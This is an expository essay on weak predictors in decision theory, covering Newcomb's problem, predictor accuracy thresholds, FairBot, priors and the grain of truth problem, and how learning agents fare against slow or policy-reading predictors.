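# Weak predictors in decision theory and what happens as a predictor is made weaker

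## Newcomb's problem and the ways a predictor can be weak

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. In an ordinary decision problem, the outcome depends on the agent's act and on facts unrelated to how the agent decides. For example, the weather doesn't depend on how a walker decides whether to take an umbrella. More awkward problems include a *predictor*, a process whose output is supposed to match the agent's choice and determines part of the agent's payoff. The predictor may be a shrewd person, a brain scanner or a few lines of code. It is *weak* if it has fewer resources than the agent. It might lack any of several resources, and the effects of reducing them differ considerably.

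Newcomb's problem is the best-known problem of this family. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already guessed which the agent will choose. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is almost always right.

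| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### The case for each choice

The argument for one-boxing is based on expected value. An agent who takes one box almost certainly gets $1,000,000, because the predictor almost certainly foresaw that choice, while an agent who takes both almost certainly gets $1,000.

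The argument for two-boxing is that the million is already either in the box or not, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case. If the million is there, taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000; if it is not, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing.

People still disagree about whether to take one box or both. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Martin Gardner gave Nozick his Scientific American column to answer readers' letters. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. The rest proposed some form of cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible.

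Each argument rests on a different theory of rational choice. Evidential decision theory weighs each outcome by its probability *given* the act, so it treats being good evidence of a full box as a point in favor of one-boxing. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would cause, and an act cannot cause a prediction that has already been made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a contrast between efficacy and auspiciousness, and holds that a good decision should produce good outcomes, while mere signs of them are worth nothing.

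Nozick supported the causal side with an example about a man who does not know which of two men was his father. One of the two carried a gene that inclines its bearers to scholarship and kills them in their mid-thirties. The son would rather be an academic, but he chooses professional baseball because that choice would be evidence that he lacks the gene. Nozick reasonably called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the choice changes the son's estimate of who his father was but not the fact. Two-boxers think one-boxers make the same mistake. But Nozick cautioned that anyone who uses a clear case to settle an unclear one must also explain why the unclear one is less clear.

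One-boxers reply that they end up much richer than two-boxers. *Newcomb's problem*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, adds a bystander who bets on how players will fare. The bystander would sensibly bet that a player does better with one box, and the player has the same evidence as the bystander. Preston Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) accepts that evidential decision theorists tend to end up far richer in Newcomb problems, but denies that this vindicates their theory, because the success does not generalise to other problems. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they can also accept that an agent who expects to meet such a predictor would do well to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance, even though one-boxing is still irrational when the time comes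 to choose. This concession assumes that the predictor can detect the disposition, which a weak predictor may be unable to do.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

The simplest way to weaken a predictor is to make it wrong more often. Let *p* be the probability that it guesses correctly, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. A one-boxer gets the million when the guess is right. A two-boxer gets the million when the guess is wrong, and the $1,000 in any case. The conditional expected values are therefore:

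One-boxing: *p* × 1,000,000

Two-boxing: (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000 × *p* exceeds 1,001,000, or *p* > 0.5005. Many of Gardner's correspondents did this calculation and saw no further problem.

| *p* | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.51 | $510,000 | $491,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
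| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

A predictor barely more reliable than a coin is enough to make evidential and causal decision theory disagree, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. David Lewis gave the general rule in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). The theories disagree when the predictor's reliability exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Here *r* is 0.001, so the threshold is 0.5005. If the agent values a second half-million less than the first, *r* is somewhat larger and the threshold rises a little.

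Lewis defined a predictor's reliability as the average of two probabilities, the probability of a correct guess given that the agent two-boxes and the probability of a correct guess given that the agent one-boxes. These can be very different. A program that always outputs "two-boxing" is right about every two-boxer and wrong about every one-boxer, so its reliability is 0.5. If it only ever faced two-boxers, all its guesses would be correct, but nobody would have any reason to one-box.

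At *p* = 0.5 the predictor is a coin flip. Whether the opaque box is full has no connection with the choice, causal or evidential, and two-boxing wins by exactly the $1,000 in the transparent box. Lewis remarked that below the threshold there is "no clash between conceptions of rationality": everyone takes the thousand. So this way of weakening a predictor has a harmless limit. The advantage of one-boxing shrinks steadily, crosses zero just above the coin flip, and leaves behind an ordinary decision on which both theories agree. (Below 0.5 the predictor becomes informative again, in reverse, and two-boxing wins by more.)

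Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing at every *p*, so it has no threshold. Let *q* be the probability that the opaque box is full. Since the choice cannot affect *q*, one-boxing is worth *q* × 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *q* × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Lewis two-boxed "no matter how reliable the predictive process may be". Causal decision theorists two-box even when the predictor is infallible, because they hold that an agent who one-boxes would still have done better by taking both boxes. Some people feel that infallibility must make a difference, since the choice then seems to reduce to a million or a thousand. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, a paper in the journal Erkenntnis, argues that this thought is irrational and manifests a well-documented cognitive illusion.

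### A Prisoner's Dilemma against FairBot

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players cooperates (C) or defects (D). Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Lewis showed that this is two Newcomb's problems, one for each prisoner. In his version, each prisoner may take a visible thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the *other* declines the thousand. Replacing "the other declines" with "the predictor expects me to decline" gives Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing corresponds to C and two-boxing to D. The other prisoner serves as the predictor and need not be a good one. Lewis observed that even a poor replica of the agent may have some predictive power, and that very little is needed.

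How accurate a predictor must be to justify cooperating with it depends on the payoffs. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein use a Prisoner's Dilemma that gives each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the opponent makes the same move as the agent with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3 − 2*p*, so cooperating is better only when *p* is above 0.75. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who matches the agent 90% of the time. Causal decision theory still defects, because it treats the opponent's move as settled independently of the agent's. Soares and Fallenstein object that this ignores a logical connection between the moves, since two copies of one program cannot make different moves even if neither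 move causes the other.

Unlike a fellow prisoner, Newcomb's predictor has no stake in the game and only tries to match the agent's choice. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues, describes a program that behaves in roughly this way. The program, FairBot, plays against other programs, and the players can read each other's source code. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, that its opponent cooperates with it. The paper calls the Prisoner's Dilemma with exchanged source code analogous to Newcomb's problem. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, made the comparison more directly in August 2019, in an exchange with Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the comments on Lukas Finnveden's short post *Formalising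 decision theory is hard* (2019). She wrote that Newcomb's paradox is essentially a Prisoner's Dilemma against a FairBot, in which the predictor fills the box (plays C) when it establishes that the agent will one-box (play C), and otherwise leaves it empty.

FairBot closely resembles Newcomb's predictor, but it makes only one kind of mistake. If the axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, but it may well fail to find a proof that a cooperator will cooperate. In Newcomb's terms, a two-boxer always gets $1,000, and a one-boxer gets $1,000,000 with probability *b*, the chance that FairBot finds the proof. One-boxing then has the higher conditional expected value if *b* × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000, which requires only that *b* exceed 0.001. By evidential reasoning, a FairBot that misses 99% of cooperators is therefore still well worth cooperating with.

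### What it takes to have a predictor inside the prior

In Newcomb's problem, the agent starts with a true description of the predictor. Kosoy objected in the 2019 exchange that real agents have to learn everything they know, so it makes little sense to ask what an agent should do about a predictor without asking how the agent came to believe in it.

A standard model of learning begins with a *prior*: a set of hypotheses and a weight for each. A hypothesis is a rule that gives, for every history of actions and observations so far, the probability of the next observation. "The opaque box is full whenever I one-boxed last time" is a hypothesis. The agent forecasts with the weighted mixture of all its hypotheses,

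ξ(history) = Σ *w*(ν) × ν(history),

where ν runs over the hypotheses and *w*(ν) is the weight of each. After every observation it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what actually happened, and rescales, so that hypotheses which forecast badly lose weight.

This works well if the true environment is somewhere in the set. Suppose its weight is one in a thousand. Then the mixture gives any course of events at least a thousandth of the probability that the truth gives it, and the false hypotheses can never get further ahead than that. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, calls this condition the *grain of truth* and states the consequence: the agent's forecasts converge to the true distribution. (The guarantee covers what happens under the choices the agent really makes. An agent that never one-boxes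 may never find out what one-boxing would have earned.)

It is difficult for an agent to have such a set. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Scott Garrabrant illustrate this with AIXI, an idealised agent due to Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment and halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in the length of its program. But AIXI is not computable, so it does not occur among its own hypotheses. An agent that is part of the world, by contrast, is smaller than its environment and cannot store even one accurate model of the whole. Kosoy made much the same point in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that most theory of reinforcement learning assumes that some hypothesis is correct, while the real world is too complex for any model to capture.

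To cope with a predictor, however, an agent needs to model only the predictor, not the whole world. A predictor is *inside the prior* when some hypothesis with positive weight computes its output for every history that could arise, within the resources the agent can spend. For example, if a predictor outputs whichever choice the agent made more often in the last eleven rounds, the agent can reproduce it by storing eleven choices and counting them, so almost any learning agent could include it among its hypotheses. If the predictor instead runs a full copy of the agent, then to work out its output the agent must run a hypothesis that runs the agent, which runs the hypothesis in turn. Barasz and colleagues run into the same regress when two programs try to simulate each other, which is partly why FairBot looks for proofs instead.

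Two learning agents that model each other face a related circularity. If one enlarges its set of hypotheses to include the other, its best policy may change, and the new policy may fall outside the other agent's set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) resolves this with a class of environments rich enough to contain other Bayesian agents of equal power. The solution requires a *reflective oracle*, which no ordinary bounded agent has. This hypothetical device answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it.

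A predictor's lack of computing power can therefore help the agent. Kosoy wrote that a weak predictor that learns from past choices is "fully inside the agent's prior", and the agent can discover how it works. However, a predictor can be easy to model even if its predictions don't depend on how the agent chooses. A program that outputs "two-boxing" for everybody is extremely easy to model, but an agent who models it perfectly learns only that one-boxing earns nothing.

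### Other resources a predictor can lack

A predictor's computing power is how many steps it can run and how much it can store. An agent with far more computing power than the predictor can work out the prediction before choosing, a situation known as Agent Simulates Predictor. It can even do the opposite of whatever was predicted, which is called *diagonalising*. Then *p* is no longer a fixed feature of the predictor, as it was in the accuracy case, because the same program might be right always or never, depending on how the agent uses the prediction. Giving the predictor more computing power doesn't guarantee accuracy, because, as Kosoy notes, a perfect predictor needs either an agent that does not randomise or access to the agent's random bits.

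A predictor that reasons by proof can be stuck even with unlimited time if its axioms are too weak. Barasz and colleagues give the example of DefectBot, a program that always defects. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, it contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but it cannot prove that no such proof exists. Adding the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent makes this provable. One of their programs, PrudentBot, uses the stronger system to check how its opponent treats DefectBot. With only the weaker system, it would lose the ability to cooperate with a copy of itself. Limiting the *length* of the proofs a program may examine restricts its computing power rather than its axioms.

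A predictor may also have too little data. A fast computer that knows only the agent's shoe size will not predict much. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) makes the predictor's data central to Newcomb's problem. On its analysis, an agent prefers one-boxing if it believes that those data make the predictor "quasi-omniscient".

A predictor can also be weak because it has had little time to reason, which is easy to confuse with having little computing power. In Demski's example, the agent and the predictor reason at the same time, but the predictor is much slower. When the agent acts, the predictor has done only a little reasoning, but it may still have seen some of what the agent did early on. A slow predictor can therefore predict an agent that settles its choice early, but not one that deliberates until the last moment. Demski had in mind a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns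 probabilities to mathematical statements and gradually improves them.

It also matters whether the predictor examines the agent's past choices, source code, or current policy, meaning the rule by which the agent will choose as things now stand. Several of Gardner's readers sensed this in the 1970s, saying that their answer depended on whether the prediction came before or after they had begun to consider the problem. If it came after, they would try to settle on one box so that the predictor would detect it, and some hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. (Nozick thought they underestimated the predictor.) If it came before, they would take both, since their deliberation couldn't affect the prediction.

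An agent's past choices matter only if there is more than one round. Christoph Schmidt-Petri, in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2005), takes from game theory the conclusion that one should take one box if the problem repeats an indefinite number of times and both if it occurs once. A predictor can read the agent's source code even in a single round, but the agent's choice does not change the code that the predictor has already read. Kosoy expects a learning agent to end up one-boxing against a weak predictor that learns from the agent's choices, and two-boxing against one that analyses the agent's code and ignores its choices. The agent's current policy is an intermediate case between past choices and source code, because learning can change the policy from round to round while the code stays the same.

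A predictor's accuracy can fall to that of a coin flip without creating a puzzle. In 2019, Kosoy doubted that the other kinds of weakness also have a sensible limit. She wrote, "The notion of 'weak predictor' taken to the limit leads to absurdity", and added that it might do so even before the limit. Demski agreed that some predictor must be so weak that the agent should not care about it, but neither said where that point lies.

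## A predictor that learns from the agent's past choices

If an agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, the predictor can watch its past choices and predict that it will keep choosing the same way, without needing a brain scanner or the agent's source code. Kosoy argued in the comments on Finnveden's post that an agent whose prior includes such a predictor will learn that one-boxing for long enough gets the box filled, and so will end up one-boxing.

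She had opened the exchange with the broader claim that in a repeated Newcomb's problem, any reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns by trial and error which acts bring reward) will converge to one-boxing, "simply because one-boxing gives it the money". Such an algorithm can learn to one-box even though it picks whichever act seems to produce the most reward, as a causal decision theorist does, because the causes in its learned model need not be physical causes. If money keeps turning up after one-boxing and never after two-boxing, the agent comes to believe that taking one box puts the money there.

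The broader claim is false for some algorithms and some predictors. The narrower claim is more defensible, but a lot depends on what counts as "long enough."

### Waiting for k rounds

Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box only if the agent one-boxed in each of the last *k* rounds. The agent's one-boxing streak starts at zero, so the box is empty for at least the first *k* rounds. The predictor needs only a counter that runs from 0 to *k*, so an agent can model it easily. Raising *k* makes the predictor weaker in the sense relevant here, which is that it learns more slowly.

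The agent multiplies each reward by the discount factor γ for every round of delay. If it one-boxes for ever, it gets nothing for *k* rounds and $1,000,000 in every round after that. If it two-boxes for ever, it gets $1,000 a round from the start. The discounted totals are:

One-boxing for ever: γ^*k* × 1,000,000 / (1 − γ)

Two-boxing for ever: 1,000 / (1 − γ)

Both values have the same divisor, so one-boxing is worth more exactly when γ^*k* exceeds 0.001. At γ = 0.99, this holds up to *k* = 687, where one-boxing is worth about $100,318 and two-boxing $100,000. At *k* = 688, one-boxing is worth only about $99,314.

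| γ | Largest *k* at which one-boxing for ever wins |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 65 |
| 0.99 | 687 |
| 0.999 | 6,904 |
| 0.9999 | 69,074 |

An agent that builds up a streak of taking one box, takes both boxes once for $1,001,000, and starts again earns less than one that always takes one box. Breaking the streak gains $1,000 once but leaves the box empty for the next *k* rounds. Even with *k* = 1 and γ = 0.99, the agent gives up $990,000 of discounted money for $1,000.

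If the counter started at *k* instead of zero, the agent would find a full box in the first round, and it would do best to keep one-boxing at every *k*, provided that γ is above 0.001. So at *k* = 688, the agent decides against one-boxing because of the qualifying period. If it had already completed just one round of that period, it would keep one-boxing until the period ended.

This predictor's accuracy is a poor guide to whether to cooperate with it. It is always right about a permanent two-boxer. It is wrong about a permanent one-boxer *k* times and then right forever, so its long-run accuracy is perfect at every finite *k*, including values at which the agent should ignore it. As *k* grows without limit, the predictor learns more slowly and the first full box comes later. In the limit, it always predicts two-boxing and never fills the box, whereas a predictor weakened by reducing its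 accuracy becomes a coin flip.

How soon a predictor starts to respond can matter more than how long its memory is. Suppose it instead fills the box with a probability equal to the share of the last *N* rounds in which the agent one-boxed, and counts rounds before the start as two-boxing. One-boxing today then costs $1,000 and adds a 1/*N* chance of a million in each of the next *N* rounds, so it pays when

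(1,000,000 / *N*) × (γ + γ² + … + γ^*N*) > 1,000.

At γ = 0.99 the sum in brackets is just under 99 for large *N*, so one-boxing is worthwhile for any *N* below 99,000. With the streak predictor, one-boxing stops being worthwhile for the same agent at *N* = 688, because that predictor gives no reward until the whole streak is complete.

### Finding out how the predictor works

So far the agent has known the rule, but Kosoy's agent must learn it. It can do so only by one-boxing *k* times in a row and seeing what happens.

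Imagine an agent with two hypotheses. It gives weight *w* to "the box fills after *k* rounds of one-boxing" and the rest to "the box never fills". It considers one-boxing for *k* + 1 rounds, continuing for ever if the box fills and two-boxing for ever if it doesn't. At γ = 0.99, this plan beats two-boxing from the start when *w* exceeds the following values:

| *k* | Weight needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 1 in 16,000 |
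| 100 | about 1 in 570 |
| 500 | about 15% |
| 687 | about 99.7% |

Almost any suspicion justifies the experiment when *k* is small, but the agent must be fairly confident of the answer to run it when *k* is large. Unless γ is very close to 1, whether the agent experiments therefore depends on how much weight its prior gives the predictor, not just on whether the prior includes it.

Leike (2016) proved more generally, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior can make a Bayesian agent misbehave drastically, even if it considers every computable environment. He recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. Sooner or later such an agent draws "the box fills after *k* rounds" and tries it. Leike proved that the value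 of a Thompson sampler's policy converges to that of the best policy. He also proved that its total losses grow more slowly than time if the environment lets the agent recover from mistakes. The streak predictor meets this condition, since *k* rounds of one-boxing are always enough to get the box filled again.

A streak of one-boxing is an obvious thing to try, but the behavior an opponent rewards can be much harder to find. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, describe an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma that defects until the other player has produced a particular sequence of moves, like a password. An opponent with *n* internal states can hold a password of *n* − 1 moves. Whatever the other player does, some password of that length will not appear in the first 2^(*n* − 1) moves. With 21 states, that is more than a million rounds.

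A predictor built this way would be tiny, and an agent could easily include it among its hypotheses. But at γ = 0.99, a million dollars a million rounds from now is worth essentially nothing, so the agent would be right not to look for the password. Kosoy's argument holds for this predictor only if the agent is extremely patient.

### The dispute over discounting

Demski immediately raised the problem of impatience. If encounters with the predictor are far enough apart, the $1,000 from two-boxing today outweighs anything that one-boxing would bring later. For example, in the *k*-round model with *k* = 1, a discount factor of 0.99 per day, and 688 days between encounters, one-boxing today costs $1,000 and adds $1,000,000 at the next encounter, which is worth about $993 today. The agent therefore two-boxes every time. Yet Demski said it would prefer to have been the sort of agent that predictably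 one-boxes, and would be willing to commit now to one-boxing at the next encounter.

Kosoy answered that this agent *should* two-box, because it prefers a short-term gain to its future. If it can make a commitment that the predictor sees, it will, because it can then take both boxes today and still find the box full next time.

Demski objected that this made the discounting "wrong" in the way that hyperbolic discounting is wrong, where a person's preference between two future rewards flips as they get closer. The comparison seems mistaken, because with a constant γ the relative value of two dated rewards never changes, and in the example two-boxing maximises the discounted total from every round onward. The agent wants to commit because a commitment would influence the predictor for free, while influencing it by one-boxing costs $1,000. When the time came, the agent would want to break its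 commitment and take both boxes, but so would a perfectly patient agent at a final encounter.

Demski's next version is harder to answer. The agent and the predictor both think for a while before the first round, so the predictor's opening guess is probably right. An agent that would one-box then gets the million in the first round, and however impatient it is, $1,000,000 today is better than $1,000 today. Kosoy objected that an agent with far more computing power than the predictor can work out the guess and do the opposite, so one can't assume that the guess will be right. Kosoy also objected that the agent would have to learn somehow that opening guesses are reliable. If it learned this by meeting many predictors one after another, for example, it would again learn that one-boxing brings cooperation. Demski replied that an agent could defeat the prediction but has no particular reason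 to.

By this point the two of them were no longer discussing a predictor that learns only from past choices. Demski's new predictor can make a good first guess because it has the agent's source code, not because of the discount rate. He accepted that a steep discounter does well to two-box if the first guess is fixed or random and only later guesses are any good, so the two agree about the *k*-round predictor.

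Demski also asked about an agent that knows it is facing its last problem of this kind. Two-boxing can no longer reduce its future rewards, so it two-boxes. A predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty. Then nothing the agent does in the second-to-last round can affect the last, so it two-boxes there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists know this argument from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Fortnow and Whang note that rational players who play a fixed number of rounds will always defect.

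But the unravelling requires a predictor that anticipates the agent's future choices, and the *k*-round predictor uses only past ones. If there are exactly 100 rounds and *k* = 5, a patient agent one-boxes in the first 99 rounds and two-boxes in the last. It one-boxes in round 99 because this keeps the box full for round 100, whatever it plans to do then. It earns $95,001,000 in total, compared with $100,000 for two-boxing in every round.

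Kosoy's more basic answer was that she studies what happens as γ approaches 1, not as time runs on with γ fixed. She argued that if an agent cares mostly about the next thousand years, how well it is doing in a million years matters little. She added that the agents she finds interesting start out ignorant, and an ignorant agent with a steep discount has no time to learn. As a compromise, she described an algorithm that takes a lower bound on γ as an input and guarantees better performance as the bound rises.

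The results of the *k*-round model depend heavily on this choice. Multiplying both totals by 1 − γ gives each policy's value per round, which is γ^*k* × 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing.

- Fix *k* and let γ approach 1. The value of one-boxing approaches $1,000,000, so one-boxing wins however slow the predictor is.
- Fix γ and let *k* grow without limit. The value of one-boxing approaches zero, so two-boxing wins however patient the agent is.

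Whether a very patient agent should one-box against a very slow predictor therefore depends on how patient the agent is relative to how slow the predictor is. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of rounds the agent cares about. If *k* is *c* times that number, γ^*k* approaches e^(−*c*) as γ approaches 1, so one-boxing wins when *c* is below the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. For an agent that cares about the next hundred rounds, one-boxing wins even with a delay of almost seven hundred rounds.

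Kosoy's limit is reasonable for a theory of learning, since it describes what an agent would do if it had time to learn. But it guarantees one-boxing for every finite *k*, because it fixes how slow the predictor is before making the agent patient. Demski's steep discounter is too impatient, relative to the predictor's slowness, to one-box. Working out when a given agent should stop caring about a given predictor requires keeping both *k* and the agent's patience finite.

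### How the weaker player can gain

Well before this exchange, the game theorists Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded versus unbounded rationality*, considered a repeated game between a player with unlimited powers of reasoning and a player who can use only strategies that a *connected finite automaton* can carry out. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that moves between them according to what its opponent does. Connected here means that some course of play leads from any state to any other. The *k*-round predictor is a connected finite automaton because it has *k* + 1 states, one for each value of its counter, and can get from any state to any other, since two-boxing returns the counter to zero and one-boxing raises it.

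Gilboa and Samet showed that the unbounded player has a dominant strategy, one that does best against every such automaton. As in Kosoy's result, which concerns a different setting, the stronger player can learn how the weaker one works and respond optimally. Gilboa and Samet's players judge a strategy by its average payoff over an endless game, so a finite period of experiment does not lower that average.

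The restriction to connected machines rules out what Fortnow and Whang call "vengeful" strategies, which punish a player forever for an early move. An example is a predictor that never fills the box again once the agent has two-boxed. The agent could discover this rule only by two-boxing, when it would be too late to use the knowledge. To allow such opponents, Fortnow and Whang give the learner a grace period and compare its strategy only with others that make the same moves during that period. Under this weaker standard, they extend the result to all finite automata.

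Gilboa and Samet found that in some games a weaker player can exploit the dominant strategy of a player with unlimited reasoning to "blackmail" him (their subtitle is *The Tyranny of the Weak*). The weak player knows that the strong one will find the best reply to any machine it faces, so he can choose a machine whose best reply is good for the weak player.

A small example shows how this can work. In Fortnow and Whang's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other gets 0. Take an automaton that alternates between cooperating and defecting as long as its opponent cooperates every time. If the opponent defects, the automaton defects until the opponent has cooperated twice in a row, and then goes back to alternating, starting with cooperation. The opponent's options are:

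| Opponent's policy | Opponent's average | Automaton's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate every round | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Defect whenever the automaton would cooperate | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Defect every round | 1 | 1 |

The unbounded player's best reply is to cooperate every round and accept 1.5. The automaton gets 3.5, more than it would get from mutual cooperation. It has only four states and can't reason, but it has the advantage because its strategy is fixed and the unbounded player adapts to it.

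Newcomb's predictor has no payoff of its own, so it has nothing to gain by extortion. Still, the example shows that an agent can understand a weak opponent perfectly without controlling the terms of the interaction. The *k*-round predictor also sets those terms, and the agent's superior reasoning only lets it discover them.

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the unbounded player has the advantage. Gilboa and Samet proved that it can push the long-run payoff of any finite automaton, connected or not, down to what the automaton could have guaranteed itself. Fortnow and Whang attribute the difference between these games and games like the Prisoner's Dilemma to whether the weak player can reward or punish its opponent. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the most the opponent can get in a round is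 the same whichever side the weak player shows. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is 4 if the weak player cooperates and 1 if it defects. Newcomb's problem is like the Prisoner's Dilemma in this respect, because the most an agent can get is $1,001,000 if the box is full and $1,000 if it is empty.

These results depend on the opponent being *very* weak. Fortnow and Whang also let the opponent be any program that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for practical computation. This means its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of rounds played. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, they found one such opponent to which a best reply exists, but no computable strategy comes within 0.9 points per round of that reply's payoff, even with a grace period. So an agent can have a program for its opponent among its hypotheses and still be unable to compute the best reply.

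### Learners that credit single acts

Kosoy made the broader claim that any reinforcement learning algorithm will one-box in the repeated problem. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion for value-based learners, a large and widely used family of algorithms. These learners estimate how much reward each act brings in each situation and come to choose the act with the highest estimate.

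Their predictor responds to the agent's *current policy*. If the agent now one-boxes with probability *x*, the predictor fills the box with probability *x*. With prizes of 10 and 5 in place of the million and the thousand, the expected rewards are:

One-boxing: 10*x*

Two-boxing: 10*x* + 5

The policy earns an average of 5 + 5*x* per round, so the best policy is to one-box every time and earn 10. But at every *x*, two-boxing averages 5 more than one-boxing. A learner that one-boxes 90% of the time sees averages of 9 for one-boxing and 14 for two-boxing, so it shifts towards two-boxing. At 50% it sees 5 and 10 and shifts further. It ends up two-boxing every time and earning 5, even though its estimates were accurate throughout.

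Bell and colleagues proved that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it eventually chooses only the acts that score highest, any policy it settles on must be *ratifiable*. This means that every act the policy takes is the best one, given that the agent is following that policy. The term comes from philosophical decision theory, where a choice is ratifiable if the agent would still endorse it after deciding on it. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to two-box.

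The theorem assumes that the learner never completely stops experimenting. Without that assumption, Bell and colleagues could prove only that all the acts a policy takes must be equally good, which is true of any policy that always takes the same act. So a learner that happens to one-box from early on, and stops experimenting before it discovers the extra 5, can keep one-boxing and earning 10.

Some learners never settle. In *Death in Damascus*, an old puzzle, a man must choose between two cities while Death, who can predict his policy, waits in the city the man is more likely to choose. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes whichever act currently scores highest can't follow that policy, so it keeps switching. Demski similarly worried in 2019 that an agent that settled on two-boxing might be tempted by the hypothesis that one-boxing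 controls the predictor, and one that settled on one-boxing might be tempted by the hypothesis that it doesn't. An agent can find out which hypothesis is right by experimenting against the *k*-round predictor, but a single round of experiment against a predictor of policies supports the wrong one.

This happens because a single act doesn't affect a predictor that depends only on the current policy. In the *k*-round model, one-boxing today raises the counter, so a patient learner can give today's act some of the credit for a million that arrives later. Bell and colleagues' predictor depends on *x*, which is the same whether the agent took one box or two this time. The future is then equally good after either act, so the extra 5 makes two-boxing better however patient the agent is.

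A value-based learner can also learn the wrong choice against a predictor that *does* respond to past acts. When *k* = 1, the box is full whenever the agent one-boxed last time. If the learner keeps no record of its last choice and one-boxes at random with probability *x*, the box is full with probability *x* whichever act it chooses now. It sees two-boxing earn $1,000 more and learns to two-box. A learner that includes its last choice in its description of the situation can discover that one-boxing leads to a full box next time. So Kosoy's argument applies only to an agent that remembers enough to track the predictor's state, which is part of what it means for the agent's prior to include the predictor.

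Her broader claim does fit the more usual version, in which the predictor guesses the act itself with some fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor can't foresee. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary learning problem, since the reward depends only on the act. They consider the policy version more realistic for software, because a program can behave almost randomly while anyone with its source code can estimate its probabilities by running it many times. They also describe a remedy from earlier work, which is to use a learner that scores whole policies instead of single acts. Such a learner generally converges to the best policy it considers, which in Newcomb's problem is one-boxing.

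### When the predictor is a learner of equal power

The predictors so far have been so simple that only the agent did any real modelling. If the predictor also starts with a prior over the agent's strategies, each must include the other among its hypotheses. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed this as the *grain of truth problem* in 1993. They asked for a reasonably large set of strategies such that a player whose prior covers the set has a best reply that is also in the set.

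It is hard to find a set of the right size. The best reply tends to fall outside a set that is too small, and no prior can give positive weight to every possible strategy. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) retell Kalai and Lehrer's example of a set that works. It contains strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperate until some chosen round and defect from then on, and that defect forever as soon as anyone has defected. If a player thinks its opponent will probably start defecting at round 50, its best reply is to start at round 49. If it expects its opponent never to start, its best reply is to keep cooperating. Both replies are in the set. But the set is tiny, and the players must know the game in advance. For decades after 1993, most of the progress consisted of proofs that larger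 sets would not work.

The 2016 solution relied on reflective oracles, and Wyeth and colleagues explain how such an oracle handles diagonalisation. A program can query the oracle about which of the program's two possible outputs is more likely, then produce the other one. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle gives each answer half the time, and the program therefore produces each output half the time. Since the two outputs are equally likely, neither answer is false.

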